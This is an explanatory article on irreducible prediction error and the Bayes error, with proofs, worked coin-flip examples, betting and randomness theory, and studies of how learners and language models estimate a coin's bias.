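# Irreducible noise and the Bayes error: why no learned model can beat the best predictor of independent random events

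## What does it mean for a prediction error to be irreducible?

A prediction error is irreducible when no improvement to the predictor can remove it. The standard example is a fair coin toss, which any method of prediction will get wrong half the time on average. Studying earlier tosses does not help, because the tosses are independent events and knowing some of the results does not change the probabilities of the others. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach. It is 0.5 for a fair coin and zero for a problem like multiplication, where the inputs determine the answer. Most practical problems lie in between, and a better predictor would remove some of the error but not all of it.

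### The prediction problem

A prediction problem has an *input*, usually written X, and an *outcome*, written Y. The input can be a photograph, a list of blood measurements, a single number or nothing at all. A *predictor* is any rule, learned or not, that turns inputs into a guess or a probability for the outcome. A farmer's rule of thumb about rain and a neural network are both predictors. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known.

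The theory assumes that some process produces pairs of inputs and outcomes with fixed probabilities. The same input may come with different outcomes. In *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi give the example of a doctor who measures only the water content of a patient's body. If the patient is dehydrated, the cause could be anything from drinking too little in hot weather to severe diarrhoea. *Noise* is the variation in outcomes that remains once the inputs are known, and there is a lot of it in this example.

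A learned predictor gets its rule from *training data*, past cases with both input and outcome recorded. Its error on those cases can be much lower than its error on new ones. In an example from *Intro & Supervised Learning Framework*, an NYU machine learning lecture, the outcome is always 1, the input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the three training cases have inputs 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A predictor that answers 1 at exactly those three inputs and 0 everywhere else makes no mistakes on the training data but has a 100% error rate on new cases. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the error on this *held-out data*.

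The held-out error estimates the *expected loss* (often called the risk), which is the average loss over an endless supply of new cases from the same process. The Bayes error is a lower limit on the expected loss, so a lucky predictor can still beat it on a short test. For example, someone who guesses ten fair coin tosses will get seven or more right about 17% of the time.

### Three ways to measure error

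The *error rate* is the share of guesses that are wrong. It suits predictors that name an outcome, such as "rain" or "no rain".

Many predictors give a probability instead, and two other losses are commonly used to score them. Suppose the forecast gives rain a probability of 0.8, and code the outcome as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The *squared error* is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome, which is 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. The *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, which is 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it does not. (Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) Log loss penalizes misplaced confidence severely, and it is infinite when a predictor gives probability zero to something that then happens.

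Even a predictor that states the true probabilities has some log loss on average, unless the outcome is certain. This average is the *entropy*. For an outcome that has probability p of being 1, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

### The best possible predictor

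The *Bayes-optimal predictor* knows the true probability of each outcome given the inputs and makes the best use of it. What counts as best use depends on the loss. Write p(x) for the probability that the outcome is 1 when the input is x. To make as few wrong guesses as possible, the predictor should answer 1 wherever p(x) is above one half and 0 elsewhere, and a short proof shows that no other rule does better. At each input this rule errs with the probability of the less likely outcome. The Bayes error is the average of that over the inputs:

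Bayes error = E[min(p(X), 1 − p(X))].

For squared error and log loss, the best prediction is the probability p(x). Under any measure of error, the lowest expected loss that a predictor can achieve is called the *irreducible loss*. For squared error it is the average of p(X)(1 − p(X)), and for log loss it is the average entropy of the outcome given the input.

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) works out such a rule for predicting the sex of an abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The rule uses counts of males and females in the whole population and guesses whichever sex is more common at each number of rings, which is male up to eight rings and female from nine upwards. The counts for the two sexes are close at most ring numbers, so the rule still makes many mistakes, but no other rule based on rings alone would make fewer.

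### An example with two inputs

A smaller problem allows every number to be checked by hand. The input is either a or b, each half the time. After a, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.9. After b, it is 1 with probability 0.4. Only four rules assign a definite guess to each input:

| Rule | Error after a | Error after b | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 1 after a, 0 after b | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
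| Always guess 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Always guess 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Guess 0 after a, 1 after b | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The Bayes error is 0.25. Choosing among the rules at random does not help, because the resulting error is an average of the numbers in the last column.

If the predictor cannot see the input, its best option is always to guess 1, because the outcome is 1 in 65% of all cases. The Bayes error then rises to 0.35, even though the process is the same, because the predictor has less information.

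Adding information can lower the Bayes error. Suppose a wheel with ten equally likely slots, numbered 0 to 9, produces the outcomes. After a, the outcome is 1 if the wheel stops anywhere from 0 to 8. After b, it is 1 if the wheel stops anywhere from 0 to 3. The probabilities of a 1 are therefore still 0.9 and 0.4. A predictor that receives both the letter and the slot number can always determine the outcome, so the Bayes error is 0. If it receives the letter but learns only whether the slot number is below 5, the Bayes error is 0.1.

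The same outcomes therefore have a Bayes error of 0.35, 0.25, 0.1 or 0, depending on which inputs the predictor receives. The Bayes error depends on the process and the set of inputs, not on the model, so a statement such as "this problem has a Bayes error of 0.25" is incomplete unless it specifies which inputs are allowed.

Devroye and colleagues illustrate this with an invented student who passes a course if hours of television, daily beers and an intangible measure of things like laziness and learning difficulties add up to less than 7. The three quantities are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The Bayes error is zero when all three are known, about 0.0200 without the intangible one, 0.0224 with television alone, and 0.0296 with no inputs at all. The last figure is low only because about 97% of these students pass, so guessing "pass" every time is rarely wrong.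 A low Bayes error therefore doesn't prove that the inputs are informative.

Discarding or blurring an input can never lower the Bayes error, since the best predictor was always free to ignore it. Adding an input that has nothing to do with the problem leaves the Bayes error where it was. (A real learning method may well do worse with a useless extra input, but the limit itself does not move.)

The Bayes error also depends on how often each input occurs. In another student example from Devroye and colleagues, the chance of passing rises with hours of study and reaches one half at c hours. If every student studies exactly c hours, the Bayes error is 0.5. If study time is spread evenly between zero and 4c, the error falls to about 0.31 because most students' results are easier to predict, even though the link between study and passing is the same.

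### Coins, rules and excess loss

The table below gives the limits for two coins and a deterministic rule, with the two-input problem for comparison.

| Process | Bayes error | Irreducible squared error | Irreducible log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 70/30 coin | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Two-input problem, input hidden | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Two-input problem, input shown | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.72 |
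| Deterministic rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To reach an error rate of 0.3 on the 70/30 coin, a predictor must guess heads, the more likely side, on every toss. Guessing heads on a random 70% of tosses, to match the coin, raises the error rate to 0.42.

The difference of 0.12 is *excess loss*, the expected loss of a predictor minus the irreducible loss. Excess loss is the part that learning can remove. Suppose a deterministic rule makes the outcome 1 whenever the input is an odd number. A model that hasn't learned this rule may be wrong half the time, like the best possible predictor of a fair coin. All of the model's error is excess and all of the error on the coin is irreducible, but the error rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

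Nowak (2009), in *Introduction to Classification and Regression*, derives a formula for a rule's excess error. Only the inputs at which the rule disagrees with the Bayes-optimal predictor contribute, each in proportion to |2p(x) − 1|, the gap between the probabilities of the two outcomes. A disagreement therefore adds little error when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. In the two-input problem, the rule "always guess 1" disagrees only after b. The gap there is 0.2 and b comes up half the time, which gives the excess of 0.10 found in the first table.

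NYU's lecture divides excess loss into three parts. Approximation error arises when the model can only represent rules that are too simple. Estimation error comes from having finite training data, and optimisation error comes from a training procedure that stops short of the best fit. Larger models, more data and better training can reduce these errors, but they don't affect the irreducible loss.

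A predictor can have no excess loss under one measure and a lot under another. One that gives heads a probability of 0.99 on every toss of the 70/30 coin makes the best guess each time, so it reaches the Bayes error, but its log loss is about 2.0 bits, against an irreducible 0.88. Similarly, an input can lower the irreducible log loss without lowering the Bayes error. If the outcome in the two-input problem is instead 1 with probability 0.9 after a and 0.6 after b, the best guess is 1 in either case, and the Bayes error is 0.25 with or without the input. The input still lowers the irreducible log loss from 0.81 bits to 0.72, because it carries information about the outcome's probability even though it doesn't change the best guess.

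For outcomes that are quantities, such as a person's income, James (2023), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, writes the outcome as f(X) + ε. Here f(X) is the part that the inputs determine and ε is a random term that averages to zero. If a model predicts g(X), its expected squared error at a given input is

[f(X) − g(X)]² + Var(ε).

Better modelling can reduce the first term to zero. The second, the variance of ε, is the irreducible loss. James explains that it is usually above zero because ε may contain useful variables that nobody measured, as well as variation that nobody can measure, such as a patient's general well-being on a given day or small differences in how a drug was manufactured. Better instruments might capture some of both, so the distinction between them is not firm.

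Many researchers call uncertainty *aleatoric* when they attribute it to chance in the outcome given the inputs, and *epistemic* when they attribute it to limited knowledge of the process. Researchers disagree about what both labels mean, partly because a new input can make what looked like chance predictable.

### Where the idea comes from

The Bayes error grew out of statistical decision theory. Hardt and Recht trace the basic problem to Abraham Wald, who in 1939 treated classification as making the best decision when the probabilities are known. Engineers then applied the idea to machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered characters spoiled by worn printing or by noise in the reading device, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow also considered systems that can reject a character, and looked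 for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate.

Chow's optimum depends on probabilities that a designer rarely has. In the mid-1960s Tom Cover and Peter Hart studied a rule that learns from examples instead. The nearest neighbour rule copies the outcome of the most similar past case, and they proved that with unlimited data its error rate is at most twice the Bayes error. In the original two-input problem its error rate would settle at 0.33, above the Bayes error of 0.25, because it copies a single noisy outcome where a majority vote would be safer. As Devroye and colleagues recount, Stone showed in 1977 that voting among several neighbours fixes this. If the number of neighbours grows with the amount of data, but more slowly, the error rate approaches the Bayes error whatever process generates the data.

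## Why can no model beat the Bayes error on independent random events?

Stone's theorem shows that a learning rule can get arbitrarily close to the Bayes error, given enough data. No rule can get below it. The proof of this lower bound considers each input separately and needs little more than a weighted average.

### The proof for the error rate

Fix an input x, at which the outcome is 1 with probability p(x). A predictor has to answer 1 or 0. If it answers 1, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). If it answers 0, it is wrong with probability p(x). Its chance of error at x is therefore at least the smaller of these two numbers, whichever answer it gives. This holds at every input, so it also holds on average:

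error rate ≥ E[min(p(X), 1 − p(X))].

The right-hand side is the Bayes error, which the Bayes-optimal predictor reaches.

Most of *Proof that the Bayes Decision Rule is Optimal*, a Columbia University handout, is devoted to showing an easily missed step, that the guess and the outcome are independent once the input is fixed. The guess is then a constant, so it carries no information about the outcome. Any connection between a model's guesses and the outcomes can only come from the inputs.

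Randomizing the prediction doesn't reduce the error below the Bayes error. A predictor that answers 1 with probability q at this input errs with probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which lies between p and 1 − p. With more than two possible outcomes, the chance of being right is the probability of the predicted outcome, which is at most the probability of the most likely outcome.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a predictor that guesses heads on a random 70% of tosses is right when the guess and the coin are both heads (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both tails (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Its accuracy is therefore 58%, compared with 70% for guessing heads every time.

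Psychologists call this common human habit *probability matching*. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found strong evidence of it in a guessing game played for real money. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy...*, paid people to guess which of two or three shapes would bring a reward. One shape did so in 70% of the 240 trials. People picked it about 70% of the time in the first 60 trials and more often later, and the increase was steeper with three shapes. Baboons tended to settle on the best shape in both versions, as long as wrong answers simply went unrewarded.

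Saldana and colleagues think that people match because they are looking for a pattern, which is harder to do with three shapes. In earlier experiments they review, people who matched on random sequences did better than others when there was a pattern, and people were more likely to stick with the best option after hearing that the sequence was random. Matching is a poor strategy for independent events, but it may come from looking for patterns, which helps when they exist.

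Matching the coin's probabilities is the right behaviour when the task is to imitate the coin instead of guessing its outcome. Language models can fail at this by giving the more likely answer too often. In one test in *Failure to Mix* (2025), the prompt asked for a random answer that should have been "0" 60% of the time, and all five models gave "0" almost every time.

### Squared error and log loss

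For squared error, write p for the true probability at some input and g for the forecast. The difference between outcome and forecast has two parts:

Y − g = (Y − p) + (p − g).

Squaring it gives (Y − p)², (p − g)² and a cross term, 2(Y − p)(p − g). With the input fixed, p − g is a constant and Y − p averages to zero, so the cross term averages to zero as well. The average of (Y − p)² is the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p). That leaves

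expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (p − g)².

The forecast appears only in the second term, which is zero when g = p and positive otherwise. Nowak uses the same argument for numerical outcomes, where the best prediction is the average outcome at each input.

*Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (Nakatani and Hashimoto, 2026) applies this formula to clinical risk models. The first term, the irreducible error, is the same for any two models tested on the same population, so it cancels when one model's error is subtracted from the other's. The difference is therefore all excess loss, even if the size of the irreducible error is unknown. The paper also shows that a new input lowers the irreducible squared error by exactly the variance it adds to the ideal forecast. In the two-input problem, the ideal forecast is 0.65 when the input is hidden and either 0.9 or 0.4 when it is shown.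 This adds a variance of 0.0625, which equals the drop in irreducible error from 0.2275 to 0.165.

For log loss, suppose the outcome is 1 with probability p and the forecast is q. The average loss is −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q). Adding and subtracting the entropy H(p) turns this into

average log loss = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D(p‖q) is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average number of extra bits that a forecaster loses by stating q when the truth is p. (It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q usually changes it.)

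The divergence is never negative. The proof uses the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Measured in nats,

−D(p‖q) = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0.

Equality requires q = p. So no forecast has an average log loss below the entropy, and only the true probability reaches it. The same proof works for any number of outcomes.

Log loss also measures compression. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that a model that assigns probability q to an outcome can be turned into a code that encodes that outcome in −log₂ q bits. A model whose average log loss was below the entropy would therefore compress the outcomes further than Claude Shannon's source coding theorem allows. For a fair coin, no code can average less than one bit per toss.

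The table shows what different forecasts cost on the 70/30 coin.

| Forecast for heads | Squared error | Excess | Log loss (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 1.103 | 0.222 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 0.084 | 2.003 | 1.122 |

If a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error, since both are 0.2 from the true probability. On log loss, a forecast of 0.9 is worse than one of 0.5, which ignores the coin's bias.

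Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if only the true probabilities give the best expected result. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) studies these scores in general. Squared error and log loss are strictly proper, but the error rate is not, because every forecast above 0.5 leads to the same guess.

### Independent events

The proofs so far allow the inputs to carry information about the outcome. When events are independent, even a complete record of past events doesn't help predict the next one, so the lowest possible error depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes.

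Suppose the next event has K possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, p_K. Let G be the guess of some predictor. It may depend on every earlier outcome, on any amount of training data and on random numbers that the predictor generates for itself. If the next outcome Y is independent of all these things together, it is also independent of G, and so

P(G = Y) = P(G = 1)p₁ + P(G = 2)p₂ + … + P(G = K)p_K.

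The weights P(G = k) are the chances that the predictor guesses each outcome, so they add up to 1. The chance of a correct guess is therefore a weighted average of the outcome probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

For a fair coin, both probabilities are 0.5, so the average is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights are, and no strategy has an expected accuracy better or worse than chance. For a fair die, every strategy has a 1/6 chance of being right on each roll. Changing the method after every toss doesn't change the bound on the next one, so a predictor's expected number of correct guesses in n tosses is at most n times the probability of the most likely outcome.

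A model's size, computing power and architecture can only affect the weights. A larger network may predict "heads" more often or after different histories, but the probabilities p₁, …, p_K depend only on the coin. Expected log loss also has a lower limit that no model can change, because for any forecast it equals the entropy plus a divergence that can't be negative. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies this split to language models, where more parameters and more data reduce only the divergence.

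Y must be independent of everything the predictor sees taken together, not just of each part separately. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and Y is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Y is independent of either coin alone, but a predictor that sees both coins gets Y right every time.

### Assumptions that can fail

A predictor can beat the largest outcome probability if one of the following assumptions is false.

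- The outcome does not leak into the inputs. Suppose a model has to diagnose a disease from hospital records, and the records list a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis. The model can then read off the answer. It will look excellent in testing and be of little use for new patients who have no diagnosis yet.
- The events are independent. Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats its last value 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time. Half of its values are 1s in the long run, as with a fair coin, but a predictor that repeats the last value is wrong only 10% of the time.
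- The probabilities stay the same, or the predictor cannot tell when they change. If someone alternates between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, about half of all tosses are heads. A predictor that notices the alternation has an error rate of 0.1.
- The prediction does not influence the outcome. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank. In some animal experiments, a reward assigned to one option stays there until the animal chooses it, so each choice affects later rewards. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* notes that the best strategy is then close to matching.

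In the first three cases the Bayes error is still a limit, but informative inputs make it lower than the outcome frequencies alone would imply. The fourth case is different because the outcome probabilities depend on the forecast. If every forecast came true because people believed it, the predictor would make no errors.

### Betting systems

Gambling has an equivalent limit. A bet has *fair odds* if its expected profit is zero. On a fair coin, a winning bet at fair odds pays a profit equal to the stake. A gambler may study all earlier tosses to choose each stake, but must set it before the next toss, and that toss is independent of the stake. Each bet therefore has an expected profit of zero, and so does any system with a limited number of bets.

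Doubling the stake after every loss is a well-known attempt to get around this. A gambler who starts with $1 and gives up after ten losses in a row wins $1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses $1,023 with probability 1/1,024, so the expected profit is zero. The system guarantees a profit only for someone with unlimited money and time.

The mathematician Richard von Mises made the failure of such systems part of the definition of randomness in 1919. He required that the share of heads settle at some value, and that this value stay the same in any subsequence chosen by looking only at earlier results (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009, *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*). The sequence 010101… fails the second requirement because taking every second value gives only 1s.

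In 1939 Jean Ville found a weakness in this definition. For any countable list of selection rules, he built a sequence that satisfies all of them with a long-run frequency of one half, yet in which the 1s never outnumber the 0s. If the lead of the 0s also grows without limit, a gambler who bets a small fixed sum on 0 every time never goes into debt, and their winnings grow without limit.

Ville therefore replaced selection rules with betting strategies, called *martingales*. The gambler starts with a fixed sum, may stake any part of it on either outcome, and can't borrow. If m(x) is the gambler's capital after a sequence of tosses x, the rule for a fair coin is

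m(x) = ½ [m(x0) + m(x1)],

where x0 and x1 are the two ways the sequence can continue. The capital before a toss is the average of the two possible amounts after it.

Ville proved that a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching $C. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $C. After any number of tosses, the expected capital is still $1. Since the capital is never negative, a chance above 1/C of holding $C would make the expected capital more than $1. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reports that Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin.

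Bienvenu and Shen show that every martingale, which represents a gambler's capital in a fair game, is a ratio Q/P, where P is the house's probability for the observed sequence and Q is the probability under some other forecast. The base-2 logarithm of the capital is therefore the number of bits by which Q's total log loss is lower than P's. If the house's probabilities are correct, the chance that Q ever gets 10 bits ahead is at most 1 in 1,024, however long the game lasts.

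A gambler can make money if the house has the probabilities wrong. Suppose it offers even odds on the 70/30 coin, and a gambler stakes 40% of their capital on heads each time. The base-2 logarithm of their capital grows by an average of 0.119 per toss, so the capital doubles about every eight tosses in the long run. This growth rate equals the excess log loss, in bits, of the house's forecast of 0.5. If the odds match the coin's probabilities, the gambler has no advantage.

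### Single sequences

The results so far are about averages and probabilities. They can't rule out success on a particular sequence, because for any sequence there is a predictor that already contains the right answers. Proving a limit for single sequences requires restricting the predictors and defining what makes a sequence random.

The usual restriction is that a predictor must be *computable*, meaning a program can carry it out. Per Martin-Löf published the standard definition of a random sequence in 1966. A Martin-Löf test is a program that, for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, lists a set of infinite sequences whose total probability is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to all of these sets. For instance, the k-th set could contain all sequences with a 0 in each of the first k even positions. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it passes every such test.

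Each test is a program, so there are only countably many tests, and each excludes a set of sequences with probability zero. A fair coin therefore produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1. If tests didn't have to be programs, no sequence would pass them all, because any single infinite sequence has probability zero and a test could be made specially to exclude it. A pseudorandom sequence always fails some test, because the test can include the program that generates it.

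Claus-Peter Schnorr connected this definition to betting by proving that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no martingale in a certain class, which includes all the computable ones, wins an unlimited amount on it. This gives a short proof of the prediction limit for fair coins. Suppose that, at arbitrarily late points in the sequence, a computable predictor had been right on at least 51% of the tosses so far. At each of those points, a gambler who had staked 2% of their capital on every guess would have grown it by an average of at least about 0.02% per toss. If the predictor had reached 51% after 100,000 tosses, $1 would have become at least nearly half a billion dollars, and the capital would eventually pass any limit. No computable strategy can do this on a Martin-Löf random sequence, so no such predictor exists.

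Dębowski and Steifer (2020), in *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points*, prove the limit for the much wider class of stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics don't change over time and can be learned from one long run. On every random sequence from such a process, no computable predictor has a long-run error rate below the Bayes error given the whole past, and no computable forecaster has a long-run log loss below the corresponding entropy. With probability 1, though not necessarily on every random sequence, both limits also hold for predictors that no program could carry out.

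### A universal predictor that reaches the limit

In *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (July 2026), Leshem considers whether one program can predict nearly as well as every other program on every sequence, random or not. No program can do this if its competitors include all computable predictors. For any computable predictor, another program can compute the predictor's next forecast and output the outcome that is less likely under that forecast. Repeating this produces a computable sequence on which the predictor loses at least a third of a point per step, while a program with the sequence built in makes no mistakes.

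Leshem therefore considers only *primitive recursive* predictors. These are, roughly, programs that always finish because the number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop starts. This very large class includes trained language models with fixed weights, given finite precision and a suitable bound on their computation.

The "superpredictor" works through a list of all these programs, adding program number e at step e(e + 1)/2. It forecasts with a weighted average of the programs added so far, and a program's weight shrinks exponentially as its errors accumulate. After N steps, the superpredictor's total loss exceeds that of any given program by at most a multiple of √N plus a constant, where the multiple and the constant depend on the program. The average excess per step therefore goes to zero.

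The superpredictor's error rate converges to the Bayes error on a Martin-Löf random sequence from any stationary ergodic process with computable probabilities, and no computable predictor does better on such a sequence. The superpredictor can also learn a pattern hidden in noise. If noise flips each bit of a primitive recursive sequence independently with a fixed probability, say 10%, its error rate approaches 10%. On fair coin flips, its error rate approaches 50%.

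The superpredictor is unnecessary for a single biased coin. Leshem points out that guessing whichever side has come up more often so far is enough to reach the Bayes error, without knowing the bias in advance. The superpredictor is mainly of theoretical interest, because the programs it runs always finish but may take an extremely long time. Ray Solomonoff's earlier universal predictor, which mixes all computable probability models, learns an even wider range of processes, but no program can compute it exactly.

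### What remains predictable

Fair coin flips also show why the superpredictor's excess has to grow like √N. Every predictor gets half of them wrong on average. But chance usually gives one side a small lead, so either "always heads" or "always tails" usually does better than that, though nobody can know in advance which. In 10,000 flips, the better of the two makes on average about 40 fewer mistakes than the expected 5,000.

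The size of such leads is quite predictable. The number of heads in n fair flips has an average of n/2 and a standard deviation of ½√n. For 10,000 flips, the standard deviation is 50, so the total falls within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. The total stays this close because the flips are independent, so their deviations have no tendency to go in the same direction and largely cancel.

Predicting the total number of heads is a separate problem with its own irreducible loss. For 10,000 fair flips, the best guess is 5,000, which is exactly right only about 0.8% of the time. The share of heads becomes easier to predict as the number of flips grows. About 95% of the time, it is between 49% and 51% in 10,000 flips, and between 49.9% and 50.1% in a million.

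## What does a model learn when it is trained on noise?

A predictor that knows a coin's bias has the lowest possible expected loss from the first toss. A learner has to estimate the bias from the flips it has seen, and its estimate is a little off, so it has some excess loss. Only the bias helps predict new flips. A large enough model can also memorize the individual flips it was trained on, but this only lowers its error on the training data.

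### The cost of learning a coin's bias

After k heads in n flips, the obvious forecast for heads is k/n. Under log loss this is dangerous. After three heads in three flips, it gives tails a probability of zero, and the first tail then brings an infinite loss. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts:

forecast for heads = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

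Three heads in three flips now give a forecast of 0.8. Laplace derived the rule by treating every possible bias as equally likely before the first flip (Mourtada, 2025, *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*).

The excess log loss of a forecast q is the divergence D(p‖q). When q is close to p, this is approximately

(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)) nats.

The share of heads in n flips has variance p(1 − p)/n, and Laplace's forecast has nearly the same for large n. Substituting this variance for (q − p)² cancels the factor p(1 − p) and leaves an average excess of about 1/(2n), whatever the coin's bias. That is 0.005 nats after 100 flips and 0.0005 after 1,000. The approximation is rougher for short sequences. After 10 flips of the 70/30 coin, it gives 0.05 nats, while the exact figure is 0.038.

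A coin with two heads is an exception. After n heads, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so its excess is ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)), or about 1/n. This is twice the rule's excess for other coins, even though a two-headed coin is the easiest to predict. Mourtada gives this logarithm as an upper bound for every coin. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) reviews what other methods can achieve. For K possible outcomes, the best guarantee that covers every set of probabilities is an average excess of about (K − 1)/(2n), which is 1/(2n) for a coin and 5/(2n) for a die.

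The average excess is positive at every n, so the learner approaches the limit from above. The total excess keeps growing, but slowly. For a coin that can land either way, each doubling of the number of flips eventually adds only half a bit.

Neural networks can learn Laplace's rule from examples. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on 1.28 million coin sequences, each with a new bias drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Over 256 predictions, its total log loss differed from that of Laplace's rule by −0.0002 bits, with a standard error of 0.0014. They trained a second network only on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time. On such coins, its total loss over 256 predictions was 2.29 bits lower than the first network's, as theory predicts for a forecaster that knows only those two biases are possible.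 Because every coin was new, neither network could learn its bias in advance, so both learned how to estimate it from the earlier flips.

The same pattern holds when the next outcome depends on the last one. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on random walks, in which each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour in a network of points. A predictor that counts past steps has an expected log loss that exceeds the entropy by an amount inversely proportional to the amount of data. The transformers learned more slowly. On a network with about 8,000 points, when the data increased tenfold, the part of the loss that more data could remove fell by a factor of about 5.6, compared with 10 for counting.

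### Bias, variance and noise

For squared error, the expected loss of a learned predictor has three parts. Imagine many learners that use the same method, each with its own training data from the same process. At a given input x, let ḡ(x) be the average of their predictions and Var(g(x)) the variance. With the outcome written as f(X) + ε, as before, the expected squared error on a new case is

[ḡ(x) − f(x)]² + Var(g(x)) + Var(ε).

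The first term is the squared *bias* of the method (not the bias of a coin), which measures how far the average prediction is from the best one. The *variance* term measures how much the prediction depends on the training data. The last term is the noise. The proof expands the square, as in the earlier argument for squared error. The cross terms average to zero because the noise in a new case is independent of the training data.

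Four ways of forecasting the 70/30 coin after ten flips show how the terms trade off:

| Forecast for heads | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Share of heads so far | 0 | 0.021 | 0.210 | 0.231 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.210 | 0.226 |
| 1 if the last flip was heads, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.420 |

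Laplace's rule pulls the forecast slightly towards 0.5, which adds a little bias but reduces the error from variance by more. With more flips, the second and third rules approach 0.210. The first and last rules never improve, because the first ignores the data and the last uses only one noisy outcome, however many are available.

### Language models shown coin flips

Feder and Urbanke trained their networks only on coin flips, whereas a general language model is trained on text and has to estimate a coin's bias from the flips listed in the prompt.

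Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured the probabilities that open models with up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads on average across 50 wordings. Models without instruction tuning, the extra training in following requests, gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% regardless of the bias stated in the prompt. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated bias somewhat better, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

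Example flips worked better than descriptions. Three flips noticeably improved the forecasts, though even 100 didn't eliminate the error. In a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made no clear difference, and the largest model was often worse than the smaller ones.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how models update over 100 flips when the coin changes from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. They compared the models' forecasts with a counting rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ at each new flip. Ordinary counting has γ = 1. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. For four of the eight models it was below 0.5, so the latest flip outweighed all the earlier ones together.

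Some forgetting helps when the coin's bias can change, but when the bias is fixed, it prevents the forecaster from ever reaching the limit. With γ = 0.91, the forecasts vary about as much as if they were based on 21 flips, so the excess log loss stays near 0.02 nats however long the sequence gets. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating, the ideal way to revise probabilities, and that their main fault is poor starting assumptions. This description fits the models with γ near 0.9 much better than those with γ near 0.3.

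*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, on coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. It gave the models 100 flips one at a time, with running totals, and compared each forecast with Laplace's rule. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1.

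The prompt's wording may explain part of the larger models' overconfidence. The model had to predict the next flip with a single letter, so even if it correctly estimated a coin's bias at 75% heads, it could put a higher probability on the letter for heads because heads was the best guess. Formatting also affected the results. For example, one 3-billion-parameter model's forecasts differed from Laplace's by an average of 26 percentage points with one flip per message and 15 with ten.

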